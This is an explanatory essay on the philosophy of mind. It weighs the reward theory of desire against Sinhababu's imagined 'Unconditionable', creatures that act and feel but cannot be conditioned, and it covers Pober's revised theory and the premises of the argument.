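# Desire without reinforcement learning: counterexamples to the reward theory of desire

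## Desire, conative states and reinforcement learning

According to the reward theory of desire, developed by the philosophers Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly, a creature wants a thing when its representations of that thing drive reinforcement learning, the process by which success strengthens a habit and failure weakens it. It follows that a creature without this kind of learning wants nothing, however hard it works for its aims. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu thinks this is false. In the blog post *Is "desire" a natural kind term?*, written as Neil the Ethical Werewolf (2005), he imagined the Unconditionable, creatures on another planet who pursue aims, rejoice when they succeed and feel disappointed when they fail, yet have no capacity for reinforcement learning. Whether they want anything depends on what wanting is, which is hard to define because a single desire plays several roles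 at once.

### What a desire for tea does

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the recurring example of Nora, who wants tea. Her desire affects her actions, feelings and attention. She typically makes herself a cup, and if she can't do so right away, she feels the urge to. The thought of tea pleases her, and the lack of it bothers her. Her mind keeps drifting back to tea, and tea strikes her as a good idea.

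Nora's desire for tea also affects what she learns, though ordinary explanations of the word "want" leave this out. Suppose she tries a café near her office and the tea is better than she expected. The next afternoon she is slightly more likely to go there, and after a few weeks she goes without thinking about it. The reward theorist holds that this effect on learning points to what a desire is, and that the other effects are things desires usually cause.

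The effects of desire normally occur together, but even in ordinary life one can occur without another. Janet, another of the encyclopedia's characters, craves a mango but does nothing to get one, because there are none in the house and she isn't willing to go shopping. The effects can also vary while the desire seems to stay the same. A sleepy parent does less for a child than a wide-awake one, but we don't conclude that the sleepy parent cares less. Philosophers build on such cases by imagining a creature that lacks one of the effects altogether and asking whether it still has desires.

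### Conative states and the kinds of desire

We can call whatever moves a creature "conative" without assuming that the creature has desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* classes believing, suspecting and expecting as cognitive, and desiring, wishing and hoping as conative. The usual test is which should change when mind and world don't match. If Nora believes that the tea caddy is full when it is empty, she should change her belief, but if she wants it to be full, the caddy is what should change. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit", though they have not agreed on what the phrase literally means.

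A conative state is any mental state that moves its owner towards an aim, and desire is only one kind. In The Brains Blog's *Conative Phenomenology* (2015), Uriah Kriegel describes a man called Jimmy who wants a piece of cake, intends to be in shape for the beach, deliberates, decides to eat the cake and reaches for it. His wanting, intending, deciding and trying are different conative states. Kriegel proposes that a desire presents its object as good so long as nothing overrides it, while a decision presents it as good all things considered. This may not fit every decision (one commenter replied that he picks his Saturday cereal with no such conviction), but deciding would still be different from desiring. Sinhababu also separates conative states from desires when he returns to his thought experiment in his dissertation, *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (2008). He gives the Unconditionable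 "a particular conative mental state" and only then asks whether it counts as a desire.

Conative states rarely produce action alone. Nora fills the kettle because she wants tea and believes that boiling water will get her some. Her belief is a means-end belief, a belief that doing one thing will bring about another. Sinhababu points out that two people with exactly the same beliefs may act differently because their desires differ, and vice versa. He allows that someone who moves her hand simply because she wants to move it may need no means-end belief. Having both a desire and a relevant means-end belief does not guarantee action either. A thirsty man who knows where the drinks are may stay on the couch, probably because he wants something else more.

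Nora's desire to fill the kettle is instrumental, because she has it only for the sake of the tea. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake. A father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise, still has an intrinsic desire for the child's welfare. Schroeder's theory covers only intrinsic desires. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the subject for philosophers of mind, quotes him setting aside cases such as wanting to take the bus in order to benefit the environment. The Unconditionable are therefore a counterexample to the theory only if they want something at least partly for its own sake.

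Nora's desire is occurrent, meaning that it is at work in her mind now. A standing desire persists while idle, even in sleep. Someone who wants new skates for two or three months before buying them has a standing desire throughout, though he forgets about them for most of that time. Some philosophers count only occurrent desires as real. Schroeder can't, since he thinks people keep their desires while asleep. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, compares Schroeder's desires to light bulbs with switches, which are there whether or not they are turned on. The comparison answers the objection that sleepers have desires without learning from reward. A sleeping person may be learning nothing from reward at the moment, but she still has the machinery for it, which the Unconditionable lack.

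### Learning from reward

Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, put the basic idea in 1911. When satisfaction closely follows an animal's response to a situation, the animal becomes more likely to respond that way when the situation comes round again, and discomfort has the opposite effect. Later theorists turned the satisfaction into a number and added expectation. Reinforcement learning, in this modern sense, is the strengthening or weakening of dispositions by a signal that registers how well things went compared with what the learner expected. The simplest rule for it is:

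new value = old value + learning rate × (received reward − expected reward)

Suppose Nora's disposition to go to her café rests on a value of 0.5, which in this simple case is also the reward she expects from going. The tea is excellent, and she gets a reward of 1. The quantity in brackets, which theorists call the prediction error, is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. The learning rate sets how much a single experience changes the value. If it is 0.1, the value rises by 0.05 to 0.55.

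A second excellent cup of tea raises the value to 0.595, and after ten cups it is about 0.83. Each increase is smaller than the last because the expected value is getting closer to the actual reward. If the two were equal, the error would be zero, and Nora would learn nothing from a superb cup, however much she enjoyed it. If the first cup had been undrinkable, with a reward of 0, the value would have dropped to 0.45. The rule describes a process that can run without Nora's attention, and she does none of this arithmetic herself.

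"Reward" here is a technical term for an event, earned or not, whose representation tends to produce a signal that strengthens dispositions. An event that the learner doesn't represent is therefore not a reward. Reward also differs from value. In Haas's example, drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding has a high expected value because it is a step toward the coffee. This distinction looks much like the one between intrinsic and instrumental desire, and Haas builds a rival theory of desire on the resemblance.

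Reinforcement can change what people perceive as well as what they do. Sinhababu runs his finger over the Braille in an elevator and can't make out how the dots are arranged. Practised Braille readers can, which he attributes to training that repeatedly rewarded correct discriminations.

### Learning facts

People also learn by looking, by being told and by working things out, which is different from reinforcement learning. Sinhababu illustrates the difference with a habit of his own. When he enters his room in the dark, he automatically reaches for the light switch, because doing so has lit the room many times before. He may do it even when he knows that the power is out. His belief about the power changed as soon as he learned of the cut, but his habit has not yet changed.

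The café example shows how differently a belief and a learned value can change. Suppose the café closes and a friend tells Nora so in one sentence. She doesn't have to walk to the café, or get anything good or bad out of the conversation, and she can immediately use the new belief to plan where else to go. If she had only the update rule, starting from 0.83 and finding the door locked each time, she would need five wasted walks to bring the value back below its initial 0.5.

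Factual learning can also work by correcting errors, so error correction does not distinguish it from reinforcement learning. In an example that Haas borrows, someone forecasts on Monday a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, forecasts 60% on Tuesday, and lowers the earlier forecast accordingly. The error here concerns rain, and a farmer who longs for rain could make the same correction as a bride who dreads it. In reinforcement learning, the error concerns reward, and correcting it changes a disposition to act or perceive in a certain way.

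A creature without reinforcement learning might therefore still learn plenty of facts. If someone told it that the café had moved, it could go to the new address, provided it had some conative state directed at tea. But it could not acquire Nora's habit through good cups of tea, or a Braille reader's touch through rewarded practice. This may be a serious loss, since so much human skill seems to rest on such training. Sinhababu deals with it by supposing that the Unconditionable are born able to do what we have to learn.

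### What one imaginary case can refute

A condition is necessary for something if the thing never occurs without it. *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (Swartz 1997) gives the example of air, which is necessary for human life but not sufficient, because there can be air without people. Under the traditional definition of a Cockney, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, being born within the sound of Bow Bells is both necessary and sufficient for being one.

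The reward theory has the same two-sided form. Its necessity claim is that nothing without reinforcement machinery has desires. Its sufficiency claim is that anything that constitutes some outcome as a reward thereby desires that outcome. A single case could refute either claim, but the two claims need different cases. A Cockney born in Leeds would show that birth near the bells is not necessary for being a Cockney, but would not show whether it is sufficient. Similarly, if the Unconditionable have desires, the necessity claim is false, but refuting the sufficiency claim would take a different creature.

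An imaginary creature can be a counterexample to the reward theory because the theory is about what a desire is, and so covers every possible creature. It would not be a counterexample to the weaker claim that every animal on Earth with desires also has a reward system. Sinhababu assumes, for the sake of argument, that the reward system explains human motivation and pleasure, but a single possible exception would still refute the theory. The exception does have to be possible, and a story about it doesn't show that it is, since a story can also describe something impossible, such as a mathematician finding the largest prime number.

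### Two questions

The case of the Unconditionable raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a conative state could move its owner to act with no reinforcement machinery behind it. This question is about how minds can work, so studies of brains and learning systems bear on it. The second is whether such a state, if possible, would be a desire. More facts about the creature's behaviour won't help much to answer this, since both sides already agree about how it behaves.

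For some philosophers, a yes to the first question almost guarantees a yes to the second. In *What desire is*, Sinhababu (2005) defines desire by its power to produce action, given a suitable means-end belief, and by a link to pleasure or displeasure, and he has described the Unconditionable so that they meet this definition. A reward theorist can answer yes to the first question and no to the second. According to Arpaly and Schroeder (2014), in *In Praise of Desire*, desires are states of the brain that "contingently but commonly cause impulses to act". If causing such impulses is not what makes a state a desire, then a state could cause them without being a desire. Arpaly and Schroeder could therefore agree that a mental state made one of the Unconditionable cross a desert for a cup of tea, but deny that it wanted the tea.

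## The reward theory of desire and the case for it

Schroeder set out the reward theory in his book *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). The three faces are desire's connections with action, pleasure and reward. Philosophers had based most of their theories of desire on action or pleasure. According to Christina Behme's (2005) review, the book's final claim is that reward is the only essential face. Ten years later, in *In Praise of Desire*, Arpaly and Schroeder used the theory to explain what it is to act for a reason and when people deserve praise or blame.

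### What the theory claims

According to Schroeder's definition, which Sinhababu quotes, to have an intrinsic desire that P is to use one's capacity to represent P, in perception or in thought, "to constitute P as a reward". To be averse to P is to use the same capacity to constitute P as a punishment. P is a state of affairs, such as Nora's having tea. Tea is a reward for Nora because of how her brain works, and her desire for tea consists in her brain working that way.

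Schroeder uses "reward" in its technical sense and relies on mathematical theories of learning to specify what a reinforcement signal is. With that sense of "reward", the positive half of his theory defines desire without mentioning action or pleasure: to desire P intrinsically is to be organised so that representing P tends to contribute to a signal that strengthens dispositions.

The words "tends to contribute" allow for days when Nora learns nothing. If her tea is exactly as good as she expected, her habits don't change. But the tea still counts towards her reward, and without it, her reward would have been less than she expected and the signal would have dropped. So she still desires tea. Pober locates this desire in the way the parts of the reward system connect. The theory doesn't equate it with the signal, which lasts only a moment.

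Sinhababu gives an example of aversion. A metal doorknob in a laboratory where he once worked often gave him a mild shock, and he soon found it very hard to touch except through the fabric of his shirt. On Schroeder's account, the shocks were punishments because they changed Sinhababu's dispositions in this way, and his aversion to shocks was whatever in him made the shocks have this effect.

Schroeder thinks an aversion feels different from a desire for the opposite, so he distinguishes the two even though treating them as the same would be simpler. Someone who wants Adam to be on time is delighted when he unexpectedly is, while someone averse to his being late is more likely to feel relief. Both might phone Adam to remind him, so a theory based only on action can't easily tell them apart. Schroeder attributes the difference to separate systems for reward and punishment, though the evidence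 for a punishment system is thinner. In a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection *The Nature of Desire* (2017), he writes that the brain almost certainly has one, but that nobody has clearly identified the structure that sends its signals.

### Juan learns to dance

Pober quotes Arpaly and Schroeder's example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer with a more experienced partner. Juan sees his partner approach and takes a matching step backward. His partner smiles, and the dance continues smoothly. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, the signal strengthens the connection between seeing his partner approach and stepping back, so he is slightly more likely to step back next time.

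Juan learns a step, but he desires the smile, because the smile set off the signal. He probably doesn't want the smile entirely for its own sake. Pober suggests that Juan intrinsically desires his partner's approval and wants the smile as an instance of it. Arpaly and Schroeder call this kind of desire a realizer desire, a desire for a particular instance of something one wants in general. Nora's desire to fill the kettle, by contrast, is instrumental, because filling the kettle is only a way of getting tea, not an instance of having it.

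The example depends on what Juan's brain does. Another beginner, Ana, might step back just as neatly because the teacher told her to, while her partners' smiles and frowns have no effect on her reward system. According to the theory, Ana has no intrinsic desire for approval. An observer might see no difference between her and Juan that evening, but one would probably emerge after some weeks, because partners' approval would have shaped his dancing but not hers.

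### The argument from a common cause

Schroeder doesn't claim that anyone would arrive at this theory by reflecting on the word "desire". In the entry he wrote for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concedes that learning-based theories have less initial plausibility than any of their rivals, since nobody picks up the idea of desire from lessons about reward-based learning. His case rests on an argument about causes, which runs roughly as follows:

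1. Desires are whatever causes the actions, feelings and patterns of thought that people associate with desire.
2. In human beings and other mammals, a single system is the common cause of these effects, namely the reward system, which releases dopamine.
3. What this system itself does is drive reinforcement learning. Action and pleasure are further effects of it.
4. So desires are states of the reward system, and in particular the states that make some things count as rewards.

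The opening premise, which Sinhababu thinks is false, is that desires are a natural kind. Arpaly and Schroeder use "natural kind" to mean only a category that scientists find useful for explaining, predicting and controlling what people do, think and feel. Doctors could talk about cholera, and often correctly identify who had it, long before anyone knew that a bacterium caused the symptoms. If the premise is true, people have been talking about desires in much the same way.

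The claim about a common cause comes from neuroscience, and Schroeder's 2017 chapter in Lauria and Deonna shows how it applies to action. Suppose you walk into your office and see that a new book has arrived. The sight prepares several movements, such as reaching for the book or saying the word "book", while another part of the brain holds them all back. If getting a new book is a reward for you, your reward system sends out a dopamine signal, which helps release one of the movements, and you reach. Leonard Katz, who reviewed *Three Faces of Desire* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, considers this picture of action well supported as a first approximation. He is less convinced that influence runs only from the reward system to pleasure and action. It may run in loops, which would make it harder to say which part causes the rest.

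Even if there is one common cause, philosophers can disagree about what it is. Carolyn Morillo argued in 1990 that the release of dopamine is pleasure itself, and that desires are therefore episodes of pleasure. Schroeder thinks that the release of dopamine causes pleasure, among other things, partly because rats without a reward system still seem to enjoy tastes. The disagreement matters because, on Morillo's interpretation, the same argument would lead to a theory on which the Unconditionable, who rejoice at success, might well have desires.

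In Schroeder's account of the book on the desk, dopamine helps to release a movement and also reinforces connections between mental states. So even if Morillo is wrong, Schroeder has to explain why reinforcement is the nature of the system and the release of movement is only one of its effects. His answer, as Katz reports it, is that a signal is a reward signal because it follows the rules of reinforcement learning. This is a reasonable definition of a reward signal. But someone who thinks that desires are essentially what moves people could accept it and still tie desire to the signal's role in releasing movement.

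A reviewer of Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* doubts the conclusion for a different reason. People with severe Parkinson's disease lose the motivation to act, and so do rats without a working dopamine system, which suggests that desires need dopamine to produce action. But the reviewer points out that it doesn't follow that desires are located in the dopamine system. Some desires might come from judgments about what would be best, and depend on the reward system only to produce action.

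### Where the necessity claim comes from

The facts about brains show at most that the creatures we know to have desires also have reward systems. The claim that reinforcement learning is necessary for desire also depends on the premise that desires are a natural kind. If the states that cause Nora's tea-drinking belong to a natural kind, and if what makes a state a member of that kind is its role in reinforcement learning, then a creature without reinforcement learning has no states of that kind.

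The same reasoning makes action and pleasure inessential to desire. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that we can use them to identify the kind, but that desires need not be "constituted by any of their most familiar effects". So a creature that can't move or feel could have desires, provided it could represent things and learn from reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts this consequence and admits that it is likely to seem outlandish to anyone who hasn't considered the scientific evidence.

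A weaker version of the theory would avoid both results. Behme objects that Schroeder treats the action-based theory as a claim about what is necessarily true of desire, when its supporters could present it as contingently true of a limited range of cases. Reward theorists could likewise claim only that the desires of humans and other mammals are states of a reward system, but they would then no longer be saying what a desire is.

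### What the theory can explain

If wanting tea is just being disposed to get it, then to say that Nora put the kettle on because she wanted tea is to say little more than that she was disposed to do that sort of thing. Schroeder thinks desires explain more than this. On his theory, scientists could in principle find and describe Nora's desire without mentioning kettles or enjoyment, and then discover that it makes her fill kettles and enjoy tea.

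Sinhababu doesn't think all of this should be a discovery. He defines desire partly by its power to produce action, so he thinks a theory that omits this power leaves out something essential. He also thinks his own theory leaves room for informative explanations, because it implies that every desire can produce action and pleasure, but not that every action or pleasure comes from a desire. We would learn something by finding out that Nora went to the kitchen because of a desire rather than a habit or a reflex.

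Schroeder also claims that his theory can explain how a desire keeps its strength while its effects vary. He imagines a man who has become depressed after losing both parents and a meaningful job. His wife's successes used to give him great pleasure and now please him only slightly, but we wouldn't normally say that he cares less about her. A theory that measures desire by pleasure seems to imply that he does. If his desire is a stable connection in his reward system, it could be as strong as ever while depression weakens its effects. This assumes that depression doesn't change the connection, which experiments would have to test.

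Other theorists can give a similar explanation. Sinhababu suggests that depression prevents standing desires from becoming occurrent, or at least from doing so at their usual strength. A pleasure theorist could then offer a theory of occurrent desires only, and agree that the man has the same standing desires as before. Katz points out an awkward consequence of Schroeder's emphasis on stability. Because desires for food come and go with hunger, Schroeder has to class them as instrumental, serving unconscious intrinsic desires to keep blood sugar, salt and so on at the right level. Katz finds it implausible that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants nothing else for its own sake.

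### Two senses of "reward"

If a stranger finds Nora's lost dog and she gives him £50, the money is a reward, and it would be strange to call it one if he didn't want it. In this everyday sense, Katz argues, a reward goes to someone who deserves it or has knowingly worked towards something, and it affects what people do later because they expect to get another. Experimental psychologists use the word in the technical sense, and Katz notes that the Oxford English Dictionary has no example of that sense from before twentieth-century behaviourism.

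In his view, Schroeder's argument treats the two senses of "reward" as one. Schroeder argues that theories of reinforcement learning reveal the nature of reward, and that to get a reward is to get something one desires, so these theories should reveal the nature of desire. The first premise is true of rewards in the psychologists' sense, and the second is true of rewards in the everyday sense. The conclusion would follow only if "reward" meant the same thing in both.

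Sinhababu makes the same charge about a different passage. There, Schroeder counts it as an advantage that most people link reward to desire only trivially, because nothing really counts as a reward unless someone wants it. Sinhababu agrees that the link is trivial in the everyday sense of "reward", but says it isn't in the technical sense. If one of the Unconditionable worked for years to win a prize and was overjoyed to get it, most people would call the prize a reward, although it reinforced nothing.

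Schroeder maintains that common sense already includes the idea of automatic reinforcement. In an example from *In Praise of Desire*, we can say that a pupil "learned to speak more in class" without meaning that he worked out a policy. Katz replies that common sense takes rewards to change behaviour only through conscious expectations. But even if Schroeder is right, he has shown only that people are familiar with automatic reinforcement, not that they have it in mind when they call something a reward.

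A better reply would be to stop using the word "reward". In his chapter for Lauria and Deonna, Schroeder calls the label "interpretatively loaded" and describes the reward system without it. Some perceptions and thoughts cause one region of the brain to send a signal to another, which compares the signal with an expected level, and the result affects how much dopamine the brain releases. The argument from a common cause works just as well with this description, since it doesn't rely on what people ordinarily mean by "reward". The objection therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it makes it somewhat less appealing. Anyone who finds it obvious that desire and reward go together is probably thinking of the everyday sense of "reward", which doesn't support the claim that desire requires reinforcement.

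### Pober's expected rewards

Even if the argument shows that desires are states of the reward system, that system has many states, and one could belong to it without being the state that makes P a reward, as the blog Atheist Ethicist (2018) points out. Pober agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of this system but thinks they chose the wrong ones. The system continuously tracks both how much reward the creature is receiving and how much it can expect next. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with states involved in tracking the reward being received. In Pober's Revised Reward Theory, to desire P is to have an expectation, computed by the reward system, that P will be rewarding.

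He introduces the difference with two cases. Marge has never tasted frog legs, and the thought of eating them disgusts her. At a dinner party she tries some to avoid upsetting her host, loves them, and orders them on later occasions. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one on a whim, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but it tastes far too sweet to him. If we score a full reward as 1, Marge expected 0 and received 1, and Homer expected 1 and received 0.

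On the original theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along, and Homer hadn't wanted a Milky Way since childhood. Pober finds both verdicts quite wrong, though he admits that Arpaly and Schroeder can make them more plausible. They could say that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken but didn't know that frog legs do, and that Homer wanted a certain taste and falsely believed that the bar would provide it. Schroeder is comfortable with such surprises, writing that it is "no great innovation to discover desires where none were thought to exist". But on this account Homer still lacks the desire he seems to have, for the Milky Way in his hand. On the revised theory, he has that desire, and Marge formed her desire for frog legs after tasting them.

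The expectation in question is visceral. Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish visceral expectations, which show up in reactions like Homer's watering mouth, from intellectual ones, which are beliefs. Pober uses the same distinction. On his theory, a friend's recommendation could convince someone that she will enjoy a dish, and she could still not desire it, because her reward system doesn't yet respond to signs of it. For Homer, the wrapper is such a sign. Pober identifies Homer's standing desire for the bar with the lasting state of his reward system that makes sights like the wrapper set off a learning signal.

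Pober's main argument is about timing. Desires typically make people act, and people act before they have what they want. The receiving side of the system can react to a Milky Way only when Homer gets it or eats it, which is too late to explain why he unwrapped it. The expecting side can react as soon as he sees the wrapper. Pober concludes that Homer's occurrent desire, the one at work as he unwraps the bar, is activity on the expecting side. On Schroeder's light-bulb picture, an occurrent desire is a standing desire switched on, so standing desires must be on the expecting side too.

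This is a serious problem for the original theory, but Schroeder's account of action suggests a reply. He holds that a surge of dopamine helps release a movement but isn't necessary for it, as long as some dopamine is reaching the right part of the brain. Pober takes occurrent desires to be surges of activity in the reward system. If people can act without a surge, we may not be able to tell from the timing of surges which state moved them. In the example of the new book, Schroeder could say that seeing that you have the book already registers as a reward received, before you reach for it, while Pober could say that the sight of the book is only a sign of the reward of reading it.

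### Whether a desire could be a prediction

Arpaly and Schroeder considered putting desires on the expecting side but rejected the idea because an expectation of reward is a prediction, and "predictions are true or false", while desires are neither. Homer's expectation about the Milky Way was mistaken, but his desire for it doesn't seem to have been false, though it may have been unwise. The receiving side can't be mistaken in the same way, because on their theory its response to an event is what makes the event rewarding.

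Pober answers with a distinction, taken from the philosopher Bence Nanay, between what a mental state represents and what the person who has it should do with it. Suppose Pober both believes and desires that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. The belief and the desire have the same content, which will turn out true or false. They differ in direction of fit, which on this view concerns only what he should do with them. Grey skies should make him give up the belief but not the desire. Schroeder himself thinks that beliefs and desires get their contents from the same capacities to represent the world. Pober concludes that a desire can have the content of a prediction, as long as we don't treat it like a belief.

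This shows that a state can be a desire even if its content can be true or false. But expectations of reward may not pass Pober's own test. When the Milky Way disappoints Homer, his reward system lowers its estimate, just as he would revise a belief that had turned out false. The estimate is also about how rewarding the bar will be, whereas his desire is to have the bar. Pober could reply that disappointing experiences change desires too. Most people stop wanting Milky Ways after a few sickly ones. But they needn't have discovered that their earlier desire was false, so Arpaly and Schroeder's objection still has some force here.

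The choice between the two theories also affects how much we should blame addicts. Arpaly and Schroeder compare a parent who leaves infant children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine with one who does the same to watch a football match. Most of us would probably think worse of the football fan. Arpaly and Schroeder think this is because addictive drugs make the reward system overestimate the reward the drug will bring, which adds a force to the addict's behaviour that doesn't come from the desire for the drug. They hold that people are to blame only for what their intrinsic desires show about them, so the extra force shouldn't count against the addict. On Pober's theory the inflated expectation is part of the desire, so this excuse fails, though he allows that there may be others. The reviewer of their book is also unconvinced, and sees the cravings as evidence that the addict's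 desires really are that strong.

Replacing received reward with expected reward still commits the theory to denying that the Unconditionable have desires. One of them may firmly believe that the tea on the far side of the desert will be delicious, but on Pober's theory this is only an intellectual expectation. To desire the tea, it would need a state that produces a learning signal when signs of tea appear, and a creature that can't be conditioned has no such state.

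## Creatures that act and feel as we do but cannot be conditioned

Sinhababu first described the Unconditionable in December 2005, in a guest post on the philosopher Richard Chappell's blog under the name Neil the Ethical Werewolf. These creatures can't acquire skills through reward, so in the post they "spring from the womb fully formed".

Suppose that one of them, Una, has a conative state directed at having tea, and believes that walking to the tea house will get her some. She walks there. If the tea house has run out, she is as disappointed and frustrated as Nora would be, and if it has tea, she is as excited and happy. Sinhababu describes Una's conative state by its effects, without saying what it is made of. When one of the Unconditionable is in this state towards an outcome, and believes that an action will bring the outcome about, she performs the action.

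Taken literally, this is too strong, because Una might be in the same state towards staying in bed, and she can't do both. The natural fix is to treat her state the way *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (Sinhababu 2009) treats human desire. On that account, each pairing of a desire with a means-end belief motivates us to some degree, and we do what we are most motivated to do.

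It would be hard to tell Una from Nora on any one afternoon, but differences would appear over several months because Una couldn't lose a habit through disappointment. If she was born with a tendency to reach for a light switch on the left of the door, and then moved to a house with switches on the right, she would presumably have to remind herself every time to reach right.

Sinhababu allows for smaller differences too. In particular cases, the creatures' experience and behaviour are identical to ours "minus whatever immediate phenomenological and behavioral effects" require a reward system. He doesn't know what these effects are and doesn't need to. Perhaps there is some small thrill that only a creature with reward signals could feel. If so, giving the Unconditionable every feeling that we have would have made his description contradict itself, but this clause lets him say that Una doesn't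 feel the thrill.

The clause takes away from Una only those effects that nothing but a reward system could produce. This is easier to see in the dissertation, where Sinhababu changed the blog post's "require" to "necessarily require". Because he also supposes that in humans the reward system explains motivation and pleasure, a reader of the blog post could conclude that both require a reward system and that Una therefore has neither. But we might need a reward system to enjoy tea while Una enjoys it by some other means, just as people need muscles to walk while a robot can walk with motors.

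### Granting Schroeder's science

Sinhababu grants the reward theory's neuroscience. In the blog post, he even offers Schroeder a stronger premise than Schroeder's own, that the reward system explains every human action or pleasure that a desire ought to explain. Sinhababu thinks Schroeder would find this premise more useful.

Sinhababu concedes this much to block the reply that people who know nothing about the brain may well think Una wants tea, just as people who knew nothing about chemistry might have called any clear, drinkable liquid water. He is thinking of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Putnam judged that this liquid isn't water, because the liquid in our own rivers is H2O. So Sinhababu gives his readers the corresponding facts about desire before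 he asks about Una. If "desire" worked as Putnam thought "water" does, they should answer that she has no desires.

He expects them to answer that she does. "Ordinary intuition says that the Unconditionable have desires", he writes in the dissertation, but he cites no survey. He had asked readers of the blog post for their own intuitions. Only two people commented, and only one gave a clear verdict, which agreed with his. There is therefore little evidence that the intuition is widespread.

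Because Sinhababu grants the science, his argument doesn't depend on how it turns out. If neuroscientists discovered that the reward system explains even more of human motivation than Schroeder thought, Sinhababu could add the discovery to his story and ask the same question about Una. The case also challenges a more modest claim that Sinhababu attributes to Schroeder, that the reward theory doesn't require us to give up any prior convictions about desire. Anyone who starts out convinced that a creature like Una could want things would have to give up that conviction, even if the reward theory turned out to be true.

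### The argument, premise by premise

Sinhababu doesn't number his premises, but the argument goes like this:

1. Creatures like the Unconditionable are possible.
2. They have a conative state that plays the same part in their actions and emotions as desire plays in ours.
3. That state is a desire.
4. If the reward theory is true, that state is not a desire, because nothing without reinforcement machinery has desires.
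5. So the necessity claim is false, and so is the reward theory.

The conclusion follows from premises 1, 3 and 4 alone. Premise 2 is meant to support premise 3, but a reader could accept premise 2 without being persuaded of premise 3.

To reject premise 1, a critic has to show that such creatures are impossible, perhaps because nothing could choose between aims unless something like reinforcement gave those aims their values.

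Schroeder's theory of pleasure suggests a way to reject premise 2. As Sinhababu reports it, the theory says that to be pleased is at least to represent a net increase in the satisfaction of one's desires, relative to what one expected. If Una has no desires, then her joy at getting tea represents the satisfaction of a desire that doesn't exist. Schroeder could say that she is under a lifelong illusion, like someone whose drug-induced euphoria makes things seem to be going better than they are. Or he could say that what Una feels isn't pleasure.

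Sinhababu thinks Schroeder's theory of pleasure is wrong, because a diner can be as certain of getting her favourite dessert when she orders it as when she eats it, and still enjoy eating it. Schroeder replies that people also have gut-level expectations that change very slowly, so even a familiar dessert can exceed them. Even if Schroeder is right about pleasure, his theory counts against Una's joy only if we have already decided that she has no desires. If we haven't, her being pleased at getting tea would suggest that she wanted it.

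A smaller problem with premise 2 is that Una's state might correspond only to an instrumental desire, for example if she goes for tea to stay awake. But she presumably pursues something for its own sake, and the example can use that instead of tea.

Rejecting premise 3 fits best with Arpaly and Schroeder's view that a state's familiar effects are not what make it a desire. They could say that the state that moves Una is of a different kind from desire, though its effects are similar. Whether they would be right depends on whether "desire" refers to a kind defined by its hidden nature, as "water" is supposed to.

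A reader who commented on the post by Neil the Ethical Werewolf thought this verdict on Una would resemble a kind of chauvinism. Some philosophers hold that scientific psychology determines what beliefs and desires are. Suppose, the reader wrote, psychologists found that all humans make the gambler's mistake of expecting black more strongly the more often the wheel comes up red. If the true psychology of humans defined belief, a species just like us but free of this mistake would have no beliefs, which seems absurd. The comparison helps Sinhababu only if reinforcement learning has as little to do with desire as the gambler's mistake has to do with belief. Schroeder thinks reinforcement learning is what the system behind all of desire's effects essentially does. So he could agree that it is absurd to deny that this species has beliefs, but reject the comparison with Una.

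Una can't learn from reward by definition, so premise 4 looks safe. But a reward theorist could alter the theory to include her. Her disappointment registers a gap between what she expected and what she got, which is roughly a prediction error. Such a gap would change Nora's habits as well as her mood, but it changes only Una's mood. A theorist who counted Una's disappointment as a reward signal could say that she has desires, but would have to give up the idea that desire essentially involves learning.

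Pober allows for a theory limited to humans and other mammals, because he thinks discoveries about the brain can settle the properties of a mental state in the relevant species. The blog's other commenter makes an even weaker demand, suggesting that it may be enough for a theory to be true "almost all the time". Una would not be a counterexample to either kind of theory, because both give up the necessity claim. Schroeder seems to intend the stronger version. In the abstract of his survey of theories of desire, which also appeared in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes the learning-based answer as one about "the central necessary fact" about desires.

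### A version without feelings

Una both pursues tea and has feelings about it. Even if we agree that she wants tea, we can't tell from her case whether she wants it because of what she does, what she feels or both. One way to investigate is to imagine her without those feelings.

The resulting creature, Greta, acts as Una does, but success doesn't please her and failure doesn't frustrate her. To rule out every connection with pleasure, she must also not enjoy imagining tea, since Smithies's *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* holds that the pleasure that matters to desire is the pleasure we take in imagining a thing. She must also lack any disposition to feel such pleasure. This distinguishes her from Barbara, a depressed woman in Smithies's paper who feels nothing while watching a game on television but still has a disposition to enjoy it, which her depression is blocking.

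Suppose that Una and Greta set out across a desert because they believe there is tea on the far side. Halfway across, a traveller tells them that the tea house has burned down. Una is crushed. Greta feels no disappointment and heads for the next nearest tea house, and Una trudges after her. A second traveller then tells them that the first was lying. Una is overjoyed, while Greta just turns round again. They follow exactly the same route and arrive together.

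Greta wants tea on an action-based theory, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats dispositions to act as the only essential feature of desire. Smithies calls this a pure motivational theory and contrasts it with impure ones, on which a desire must motivate and also do something else, such as produce feelings. If feelings are required, Greta doesn't want tea. She doesn't want it on Smithies's own theory either, because he thinks a disposition to act is neither necessary nor sufficient for desire.

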